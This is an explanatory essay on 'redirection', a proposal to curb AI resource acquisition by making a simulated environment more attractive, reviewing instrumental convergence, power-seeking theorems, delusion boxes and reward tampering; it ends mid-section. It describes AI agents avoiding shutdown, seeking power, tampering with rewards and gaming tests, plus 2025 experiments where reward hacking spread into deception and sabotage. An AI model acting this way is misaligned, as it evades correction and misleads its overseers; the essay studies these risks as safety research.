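# Reducing Resource Acquisition by Advanced AI Through Reward Design and Simulated Environments

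## Why an AI might acquire resources, and the proposal to redirect it

Instrumental resource acquisition means gaining money, computing power, energy or influence because they help with some other goal. Many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect capable systems to do this for almost any final goal, and fear that such systems would compete with people for resources and control. Under one proposed remedy, called redirection, developers would give the AI an internal environment, meaning a simulation, game, input stream or source of reward that runs on hardware the operators control, and would get the AI to prefer it to acquiring resources outside. Because redirection targets the motive for acquiring resources, whether it works depends on where that motive comes from.

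### Agents, rewards and goals

An *agent* is a system that has goals and beliefs about the world and acts in the way it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney (2025) gives roughly this definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and adds that a language model is not much of an agent by itself. It becomes part of one when a surrounding program gives it an objective, carries out the plan it writes and feeds back the results.

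In machine learning, a *reward* is a number that a training process or an environment assigns to an AI's behaviour. Training changes the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. A *utility function* describes what an agent is trying to bring about by ranking outcomes and specifying how strongly the agent prefers some to others. An agent's rewards do not determine its utility function. Suppose a father gives his daughter a sticker for every piano piece she learns. She may want the stickers, or she may want to play duets with her sister, even though the stickers have shaped her habits. An AI that has learned from reward may likewise want the reward, the task, or something that merely accompanied them in training.

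Her *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. If γ is 0.9 per day, a sticker due in ten days is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of a sticker today. If γ is 0.99, it is worth about 0.90.

If a girl wants to play duets for their own sake, playing duets is a *final goal*. A lamp for practising after dark is an *instrumental goal* because she wants it only to help her practise, and she would stop wanting it if she practised in the morning instead. Pocket money is useful for different final goals, since she could use it to buy the lamp, or to buy skates if she wanted to skate.

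### Why resources help with most goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalized this observation about money into the instrumental convergence thesis. He built on two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, which described "basic drives" that advanced AI systems would show unless explicitly counteracted. The thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI that wants only to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search the space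 of possible proofs.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, because by intelligence he means skill at finding means to ends. If he is right, a system's intelligence would not by itself keep it from being greedy.

Bostrom also rejects an idea close to redirection, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with no rivals would need only enough computing power to run its own mind "along with some virtual reality". He argues that extra resources would let it run faster and for longer, make backups and build defences. Even an agent that cared only about what happens within one small region of space could use matter from elsewhere to work out how best to arrange that region, and to protect it. The effort of acquiring resources would not necessarily stop it either, since self-copying space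 probes would bring in ever more material once it had built and launched the first one.

Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility will keep checking as long as doing so has no downside for it and no alternative has higher expected utility. Heavily discounting the future does not obviously help either. In his example of sending another probe in the far future, discounting reduces the present value of both the resources the probe would use and what it would bring back.

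According to Bostrom, however, acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks easy ways to gather them or turn them into something useful, or for an agent among competitors of similar strength.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a claim related to Bostrom's prose argument, using the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*. The model has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them (sometimes randomly), a reward for each state and a discount factor. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

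They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in that initial state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a switched-off state, the agent can only stay put, so it gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. If it can settle in either its current state or a neighboring one, it takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. Turner and colleagues report these POWER values for shutdown and for the better-connected room in their main example.

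The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by counting the ways a reward function's rewards can be reshuffled among the states. One action *tends* to be optimal over another if, for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings favour it as favour the other. In a simple example, an agent can let itself be switched off, or go through a door to rooms A and B and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states (off, room A and room B) in six orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of these orders, and a room behind the door has it in the other four. With 99 rooms behind the door, being switched off would have the highest reward in one order out of a hundred.

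The paper contains two main kinds of result. The first, that keeping options open tends to be optimal, holds at every discount factor but requires a strict symmetry: the futures available after one action must include a state-for-state copy of the futures available after the other. The second applies to agents that maximise average reward over the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. It requires comparing only the states or cycles where the agent can end up, so it fits many more environments. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown, because being switched off leaves them in a single state they cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions over the game's states make it average-optimal not to walk straight into a ghost, regardless of the game's own scoring.

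Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies disempower others. Their results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while real systems learn imperfect policies and observe only part of their surroundings. Designers also do not choose reward functions by randomly shuffling rewards among states. Even in the model, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment with rewards drawn uniformly at random, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3.

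### Doubts about convergence, and a reply

The best-developed philosophical doubt, in Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, concerns the amount of resources. Sharadin argues that an action makes a goal more likely only in comparison with some alternative, and that Bostrom's argument doesn't specify the alternative. Extreme resources help with nearly any goal when compared with none, but that is alarming only if agents often face that choice. Compared with moderate resources, they help only with goals that need extreme amounts. A person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin remarks that people could keep agents out of the all-or-nothing choice by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income. He offers this to show how little Bostrom's argument establishes, but the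 idea closely resembles redirection.

Bostrom's paperclip checker is a partial answer. For an agent that values any increase in probability, however small, a million dollars does slightly improve the odds of getting the gum, since it could pay for a second shop in case the first is shut. But if acquiring the money takes effort or risks punishment, a gain of one part in a billion is no longer worth it. Sharadin thinks that reasons to acquire extreme resources, where they exist, are probably very weak, so his view is closer to Bostrom's than it seems. They differ on how quickly the effort and risk of acquiring resources would fall for a very capable system, which is partly an empirical question.

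Bales and colleagues call the worry the Problem of Power-Seeking: AI systems might seek power, might get it, might cause a catastrophe with it, and developers might deploy them anyway. They review an objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that it matters little whether resources serve most *possible* goals, because human intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain the goals that future systems will have. The objection also applies to critics of convergence if they assume that an AI's desires are a random sample. It is encouraging for redirection, since developers who can influence an AI's goals might give it one that an internal environment satisfies. The same review also gives a reason for caution. Researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which protected it. It kept collecting shields when placed where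 there were no monsters, although this instrumental goal was no longer useful. An AI that learned in training to stockpile computing power might do the same.

A further objection is that an agent may not seek power even when power would help it achieve its goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the formal results, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to the informal arguments. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. To support fears of catastrophe, an argument must show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Counting the rearrangements of an agent's rewards that favour power-seeking does not show this. An agent that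 values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less will shut itself down, however many rearrangements of those values would have led it to do otherwise. The count matters only if training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements, and the theorems do not model training.

Thorstad doubts that it could, but his evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave good reasons. A reply in conversation shows that a model can recognise the right answer, but not what a more capable agent would do when given tools and a goal.

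Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He drops the reward framework and assumes only an agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. Power is then the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can bring about. If the lotteries available from one position lie strictly within the range available from another, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes prefers the second position and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. But with real options, one range seldom contains the other in this way, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

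An example with ten possible outcomes shows why. An agent can choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with nine good outcomes and one bad one, prefers the first option because ruling out the bad outcome guarantees a good one, while the second option gives it a good outcome with probability 11/12. An agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, prefers the second option because it gives a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. So even an agent that is easy to please has a use for power, because power can protect it from the few outcomes it dislikes.

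Near-absolute power is different because it is more useful than almost any other position for almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents that have a good chance of getting it, unless seeking it has very large downsides or the agent's prospects without it are already very good. Redirection aims to give the AI very good prospects without such power.

### The redirection proposal

Redirection appears to have no standard founding paper. It is discussed mostly in forums and briefly in work on *wireheading*, where an agent gets reward by controlling the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing what its designers meant the reward to measure. The delusion box, a well-known thought experiment in that literature, is a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

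Thorstad describes something similar while arguing against the power-seeking theorems, replacing the model's single switched-off state with Dreamland. This is a large network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move between any two of them in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem that implied the agent would tend to keep its options open now implies that it would tend to enter Dreamland. If the toy case above had seven dream states alongside the two rooms and the off switch, one of the dream states would have the highest reward in seven orders out of ten.

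Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter, the danger has an easy fix. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all the dream states much alike, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. He has some sympathy with the second answer, and plans for redirection should assume it. An AI with definite wants gains nothing from extra dream states that contain nothing it wants. Developers who use an internal environment therefore have to make the AI *want* what is in it, rather than rely on the number of states it contains.

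This focus on wants separates redirection from two other uses of enclosed or simulated environments. *Confinement* limits what an AI can do without changing what it wants. Cutting an AI's network connection, for example, doesn't change what the AI would do with one, so every gap in the barrier remains a danger. A successfully redirected AI would stay in its environment even if it could leave. Operators could use confinement and redirection together, and probably would, since each covers some failures of the other. In *testing*, developers put a system into a simulation to learn how it behaves, often hoping it will mistake the simulation for the real world, and then take it out again. The AI doesn't have to like the simulation for the test to work. Redirection, by contrast, has to keep working even when the AI knows its environment is artificial.

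Two other approaches are more similar to this proposal. Satiation gives an AI nearly all of the things it wants that take few resources to provide, and the other approach uses penalties to reduce an AI's reward when it gains power.

As an argument, redirection runs from four premises to the conclusion that the AI will not seek outside resources on a dangerous scale:

1. The internal environment can supply what the AI wants.
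2. The AI ranks the internal environment above its outside options.
3. Enjoying the internal environment gives the AI no strong reason to acquire outside resources.
4. All this stays true as developers retrain the AI and as it grows more capable.

The first premise depends on what the AI's utility function values. Simulated paperclips are no use to an agent that wants real ones, but digits of pi computed inside a sandbox are as real as those computed outside it.

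The second and third premises are easy to confuse. The second compares the internal environment with other things the AI could enjoy, while the third concerns outside resources as a *means* of enjoying the internal environment for longer, in greater quantity or more safely. A machine built to compute pi may value nothing in the outside world for its own sake and still want every computer on Earth, because more hardware means more digits. Bostrom's agent could likewise want outside resources just to protect its one small region of space.

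The fourth premise concerns change over time. Retraining can change a system's goals. Even if its goals stay the same, greater capability can make it worthwhile to acquire resources that were once too difficult or risky to acquire. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation currently serves its final goal will stop once it finds a situation in which something else serves that goal better.

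The argument works only if all four premises are true, so each needs strong support. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. For that chance to reach 99 per cent, each premise would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent.

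## Whether an AI would value a simulated reward

The first premise of the redirection argument is that an internal environment can supply what the AI wants. For example, a developer might train an AI to run a greenhouse. Every evening a program counts the ripe tomatoes in a camera picture and sends the AI a reward between 0 and 1. The developer then gives the AI a delusion box, which the AI can program to replace any input it receives from outside. The AI gets 0.8 on an average day by tending the plants, but it can get 1 every day by using the box.

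If the AI values the reward signal, it will use the box to set the signal to 1 and leave the plants alone. If it values its observations, such as the sight of ripe tomatoes, it will use the box to show itself pictures of tomatoes, whatever happens to the reward. If it values states of the outside world, it wants ripe tomatoes to exist. The box can't grow any, and an AI looking at fake pictures won't notice that the real plants need water, so this AI will refuse the box or try it only to find out how it works.

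A simulation that uses few resources could therefore satisfy an AI that values rewards or observations, while an AI that values real tomatoes would need a greenhouse. Whether the premise holds depends on which of these an advanced AI would resemble and how much its developers can influence that.

### Which agents use the delusion box

The idea of wireheading is older than the delusion box. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner ran a wire into the reward centre of a rat's brain and let the rat send current through it by pushing a bar. Rats neglected to eat so they could keep pushing. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard points out that the delusion box is a precise analogue of wireheading for a machine that learns from reward, since in both cases the agent's own action directly raises its reward.

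Ring and Orseau introduced the box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) to model a general danger. A capable agent will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including what reaches its sensors, and may find a shortcut to high utility that its designers never intended. Their agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. Such an agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives each a probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future utility. No computer could run it, so the argument concerns what agents would do in the limit of great ability.

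Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at the start leaves it unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an act in the environment behind it. The agent doesn't know beforehand that the box exists, but it can find out by exploring. P is the probability it gives to the box's existence, and Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for P to be as high as it must be for the argument to work.

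They consider four agents, which differ mainly in their utility functions. The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. If it programs the box to report a constant reward of 1, it can expect at least P per step. If it ignores the box, it can expect the average reward for honest work, r̄, in the case where the box exists, and at most 1 in the case where it doesn't:

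value of using the box ≥ P

value of ignoring the box ≤ P × r̄ + (1 − P)

It follows that the agent will use the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄). In the greenhouse, where r̄ is 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83. It would be about 0.67 if honest work yielded a reward of only 0.5, and about 0.99 if it yielded 0.99. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but the agent will still switch eventually if that reward is below the maximum and the agent can keep gathering evidence that the box exists.

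The *goal-seeking agent* gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and that utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose a sequence of three observations is enough to count as reaching the goal, but getting there by real effort takes ten steps. The box is then worth at least P × 2⁻³ and real effort is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent.

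The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real environment is complicated and will often surprise it, so it programs the box to show something it can predict perfectly, such as a blank screen. The *knowledge-seeking agent* gets utility by ruling out possible environments. It learns nothing from the box, which shows only what the agent has programmed, so it won't use the box consistently.

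Ring and Orseau offer these as arguments rather than full proofs. They regard the knowledge-seeking agent as the only one that behaves as designed, and the other three as failures. Those three are the promising cases for redirection. Ring and Orseau define each one's utility in terms of what the agent observes, so an internal environment could satisfy all three. If a designer writes "reach the goal" as a condition on the agent's observations, a picture can satisfy it, even if the designer had a real place in mind.

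The three agents also differ in how much they can still see while deluding themselves, which matters for safety. The reward is only one part of an observation, so the reinforcement-learning agent can fake it and still see everything else. The other two have to replace what they see, so they lose sight of the outside world. The reinforcement-learning agent can therefore watch for threats to its box, and Ring and Orseau argue that it would come to behave like an agent whose only aim is survival. This is a problem for the third premise, about outside resources, but not for the first.

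The knowledge-seeking agent is harder to satisfy. A large simulation written by somebody else would contain things for it to discover, unlike a box it made itself. But the simulation would be a small part of the world, and an agent that wants to know about its whole environment would still be curious about the rest.

### Designs that tie an AI's goals to the outside world

Most researchers who took up Ring and Orseau's result wanted to prevent delusion. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from the fact that people can avoid deluding themselves. For example, he is confident that his dogs are resting in the kitchen, although he can neither see nor hear them, and he cares about their happiness. A film deceives his eyes, but he uses it to update his picture of a make-believe world, which plays a very different part in his motives from his picture of the real one. He proposed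 that an AI should likewise first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then compute utility from the state of that model.

In his first worked example, the environment has three variables, each true or false. The agent sees two of them and gets utility 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables normally run through a fixed cycle of seven configurations, so the visible ones reveal the hidden one, but at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that a random disturbance breaks the pattern. The agent can also overwrite the two variables it sees, which gives it a delusion box. If it does so, it loses track of the cycle and its guesses get steadily worse. After 70 steps without looking, the chance that the cycle has run undisturbed is 0.99⁷⁰, or just under a half. The agent can foresee this, so it does not use the box.

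The example works because the agent has to keep observing its environment to do well. Hibbard notes that in an environment with no randomness, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, and would lose this reason to avoid the box. His case rests on two such examples, not a general proof. The designer must also know something about the world in advance. For example, a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy is useless until the agent's model contains something identifiable as John Smith.

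Descriptions of that sort are hard to write for a vague goal like making people happy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore keeps the reward but has the agent treat it as evidence about a true utility function. The agent doesn't know this function but tries to maximize it.

This isn't enough by itself, because the agent can forge the evidence. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The agent could lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second hypothesis fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent can foresee that it will end up certain that losing is worth +1. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt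 and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, such an agent values every action as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

The restriction they add uses two different predictions of the reward in any state s. B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r given all that the agent knows about the state, including the condition of its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of the state is r, given the agent's beliefs about the utility function. The agent may take an action only if, in every state to which it might lead,

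B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

After a loss with a rigged sensor, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only 1/3. Because these probabilities differ, the agent is not allowed to rig the sensor this way. If it loses without rigging the sensor, the loss is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. This is worse than the neutral position, so the agent no longer has an incentive to lose.

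The idea behind the rule is that an agent shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way an action will shift its beliefs about what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge. Seeing milk inside should convince you that there is milk, but deciding to look shouldn't. An agent that rigs its sensor is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a photograph of milk in front of their eyes. Under the rule, the reward drops out of the formula for an action's value, and the agent judges the action only by the states it brings about, using its present beliefs about what is valuable.

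Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, some of which falsified the reward. The reward-maximiser always picked a state that faked the top reward of 3. The restricted agent could choose only permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with an accurate reward signal. However, the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and they leave open how to obtain a suitable pair of predictions in a realistic system.

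*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) brought several such ideas into one framework. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that the program receives. In the running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program at first rewards rocks by mistake. The user will correct the program if the agent comes by, but the agent can also change the settings itself.

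An ordinary reward-maximiser changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and then collects both. One remedy is to have the agent judge future events by its *current* reward function, which removes the benefit of installing a more generous one. The result depends on how the agent plans. If it foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If its designers make it plan as though its current reward function would always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the correction and ends up collecting diamonds. Another remedy is to have the agent learn what the user wants from a source it can't influence. Such an agent goes to the user early to get this information.

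They address tampering with the information by using Hibbard's approach, which computes the reward from the agent's beliefs. In their second example, the agent can in effect tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. An agent that knows it has done this doesn't believe there are more diamonds, so its reward doesn't increase if the reward function reads its beliefs correctly.

All these results depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for example, other people can inspect the reward function and decide whether to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also set aside the question of whether a trained system would adopt the goal that its training process expresses. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded in a 2013 survey that wireheading remained an unsolved problem for self-improving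 systems above a certain level of ability, although many people expected such systems to choose not to wirehead.

If these designs do work, redirection won't work on agents built with them. An AI that won't tape pictures to its lens won't accept a simulated greenhouse in place of a real one, for the same reason. Developers have a strong motive to build it that way, since an agent that settles for a delusion box won't grow any tomatoes. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to hold against ever more capable agents, and try to remove the wish to tamper instead. Redirection also works on what the agent wants, but it requires developers to encourage the desire for artificial reward that this literature tries to eliminate.

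An AI with Hibbard's utility function could still value something simulated, because the function picks out its object by a description, and that object could be inside a computer. If a developer described a simulated garden on a particular server, the agent would value the states of that program, which are as real as the states of a greenhouse. It would refuse a delusion box that showed it fake pictures of the simulated garden, and the anti-wireheading designs would help keep it focused on the garden itself. This version of redirection doesn't rely on deception or on the AI valuing reward, but the developers would have to give the AI a precise goal about the inside of a machine and make that goal its main one. If they could set an AI's goals so exactly, they might prefer to give it a harmless and useful goal in the outside world.

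### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has suggested that developers may get something like redirection without trying. His "Lebowski theorem" (2018), named after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*, holds that a superintelligent AI won't bother with any task harder than hacking its own reward function. Jason Kottke's blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* calls it a tongue-in-cheek tweet and quotes a forerunner from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a clever machine first considers whether it would be easier to do its task or to get out of it.

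The argument doesn't need the claim's literal assumption that an AI would be lazy. Intelligence doesn't imply laziness, since an agent minds effort only if it takes away something the agent values. Suppose an AI wants high reward, its reward can't exceed 1 a day, and it plans fifty years ahead. It could take over the world's factories to make paperclips, which would take ten years and succeed half the time. Or it could change a number on a nearby computer, which would take an afternoon and succeed 99 times in 100. If the takeover brought no reward for the first ten years and full reward afterwards, it would be worth 0.5 × 40 = 20 years of full reward, while the hack would be worth about 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Discounting the future would widen the gap. Because the reward has a ceiling, a grand plan can't make up for its delay and risk with a higher daily reward.

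Another argument for simulated rewards starts from the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals. People who fear a paperclip catastrophe generally think it is very hard to give an AI the goal its designers intend. Yet the catastrophe requires an AI that cares about actual paperclips and would not be satisfied by a counter that reads "one trillion paperclips". According to this argument, if developers can reliably teach a machine to care about the real thing, they should be able to teach it to care about people too. If they can't, the machine will probably settle for the counter.

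The argument overlooks that training can fail to give an AI the intended goal without making it value its reward. The greenhouse AI might learn to value red, round objects, because its successes had these in common. A number in memory wouldn't satisfy it, and it might prefer a country covered in red plastic balls.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, suggest in passing that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. They worry more about future systems whose utility functions value states of affairs. If they are right, the AI to which the Lebowski theorem best applies is also the one that least needs redirecting. Easy wireheading might then act as a natural brake, which designs against tampering would remove. But the brake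 would probably hold only until somebody fixed the fault, because a developer whose product stops working will switch it off and try another design.

### Judging a change by present goals

The standard reply to Bach predates his tweet. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their systems for measuring utility from corruption. An agent decides whether to change itself by judging the consequences against its current goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill, even though he would be content after taking it, because he can foresee that people would die and he doesn't want that.

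Hibbard (2013) applies the same reasoning to himself. He predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife if he became addicted to methamphetamine, and he doesn't take it because he values them now. Tomasik (2015) thinks agents may often avoid wireheading, either because they don't know how to do it or because they understand that it would serve their current goals badly. He calls the argument speculative and thinks experience with real systems may prove it wrong.

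Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), offers a human comparison. The machine would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reward-maximiser would enter the machine and an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. People don't fit neatly into either group, since someone who would refuse Nozick's machine may still spend every evening in a video game. Their preferences about simulations seem to depend on what they would have to give up. This is encouraging for redirection, but people acquired their wants in a very different way from an AI.

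Omohundro's objection is strong if the agent's goal concerns the outside world. It has no force if the goal is the reward signal itself, because the agent also judges the hack by its present goal, which the hack satisfies extremely well without changing it.

The same distinction reveals a mistake in some explanations of the Lebowski theorem. Kottke's post describes an AI that medicates itself until it no longer cares about paperclips. Judged by the agent's current values, that would usually be a bad choice even for a reward-maximiser, since an agent that has stopped wanting reward will do nothing to keep its reward high. For similar reasons, a reward-maximiser wouldn't edit its own expectations to predict endless reward, because it can work out that predicting more reward doesn't produce more.

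Bach and Omohundro therefore disagree more about what capable agents will want than about how they reason. Bach's supporters can reply that Omohundro's agent protects a "real" goal from substitutes, but nobody writes such a goal into a system that learns from rewards. If the AI has come to care about the tomato counter, then the counter is its real goal, and it will protect the counter as Gandhi protects his pacifism. The AI need not see the count as a stand-in for tomatoes, even if its developers do. The dispute then depends on what an AI comes to care about when it is trained on reward.

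### What training on reward produces

Alexander Turner, lead author of the power-seeking theorems, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such training doesn't by default produce an agent that wants reward. His argument starts from what the reward does inside the computer. In the simplest form of *policy-gradient* training, a family of methods that developers use for language models, each update to the network follows a rule of this kind:

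change in the network = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces what the network has just done. The network need not represent, predict or value the reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought, much as the stickers shaped the piano pupil's habits.

On this view, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it. If the greenhouse AI spent its training watering and pruning and never touched the counter, the updates have strengthened whatever made it water and prune, but not any urge to touch the counter. When it later becomes clever enough to see that it could tamper with the counter, it will judge the idea by the interests it already has. It may also foresee that a reward for tampering would make it tamper more and tend the tomatoes less, and avoid tampering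 for that reason, much as Hibbard avoids methamphetamine.

Turner's argument is compatible with Ring and Orseau's. Their reinforcement-learning agent chooses each action by calculating the reward it expects, so it seeks reward by definition, whereas Turner asks whether training would ever produce such an agent. Some artificial systems plan by explicitly predicting reward, and his argument gives less reason to think that those systems won't seek it.

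It is also weaker for systems that stumble on tampering during training. If the AI tampers with the counter and receives a high reward, the update reinforces tampering. A system that understands how its trainers score it may also learn to work out what the scorer will look for, since this helps on almost every task. Caring about the score helps in a greenhouse, a coding test and an exam, while caring about tomatoes helps only in the greenhouse. Training on a great variety of tasks might therefore favour a *reward-seeker*, an AI that wants a high reward or score for its own sake. The update rule allows this outcome, but Turner argues that it needs a cause and that one can't assume it from the word "reward".

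Two experiments from 2025 show that the motives a model learns only loosely match the behaviour it was rewarded for. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a language model solve programming problems under instructions that encouraged it to game the tests. They threw out every solution that did so, removed the instructions, and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions. Afterwards it gamed the tests more often than before. Although the solutions were honest, the model's written reasoning had dwelt on the tests, and the training reinforced that reasoning too.

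In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also became more inclined to deception and sabotage in unrelated situations. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but didn't develop the wider bad behaviour. Cheating earned reward in both cases, but the model seems to have learned different things from it.

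Both results support Turner's claim that the reward alone doesn't determine what a system comes to want. They give less support to his expectation that reward-seeking won't arise by default, because in both cases the models became more interested in passing tests by any means. But a model that games a test may want a high score, the approval of whoever reads the result, or to finish the task. These motives look the same in training but would respond very differently to redirection. An AI that wants a high score might accept one from a private program that nobody consults. One that wants approval would find that score worthless, and one that wants to finish real tasks would find it a distraction. Developers could learn something about a model's motives by offering it such a score. They can also search directly for *euphorics*, inputs that a model prefers to alternatives, without first determining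 why it prefers them.

Even a language model that wanted reward would differ from Ring and Orseau's agent. Their agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so a delusion box that changes its observations can raise its reward. A language model in ordinary policy-gradient training usually never observes its reward. The number stays on the computers that run the training and affects the model only through the next update, so a delusion box around the model's inputs would not change it. After training, when people are using the model, there is normally no reward. An internal environment would have to give a reward-seeking model something it recognises as the reward it has never observed. Developers could run real training updates inside the environment, but these would keep changing the model, and possibly what it wants.

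## How an internal environment could become the preferred option

The second premise of the redirection argument is that the AI prefers the internal environment to its outside options. Developers could try to make this true by giving the AI a high reward inside a simulation, by giving it a goal that concerns only events inside the simulation, or by rewarding it for learning and supplying endless things to learn. In each case the AI would have to find the environment engaging, in a sense that doesn't depend on human feelings.

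### What "engaging" means for an AI

People call a game engaging when it gives them pleasure or keeps them from getting bored, but an AI may feel neither. For an agent that maximises expected utility, a simulation is engaging if the agent expects more utility from staying in it than from anything else it could do.

Preferring the simulation to doing nothing is much weaker than preferring it to outside plans. Suppose an AI values an idle hour at 0 and an hour in the simulation at 0.7. It will enter the simulation whenever it has nothing better to do, and an observer who saw it return every day might conclude that it wanted nothing else. Then it thinks of an outside plan that would be worth 1 an hour if it worked and 0 if it failed. If the AI gives the plan an 80 per cent chance of success, the plan's expected value is 0.8 an hour, so the AI leaves the simulation. An observer couldn't have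 seen this preference in its earlier visits, because it had no such plan at the time.

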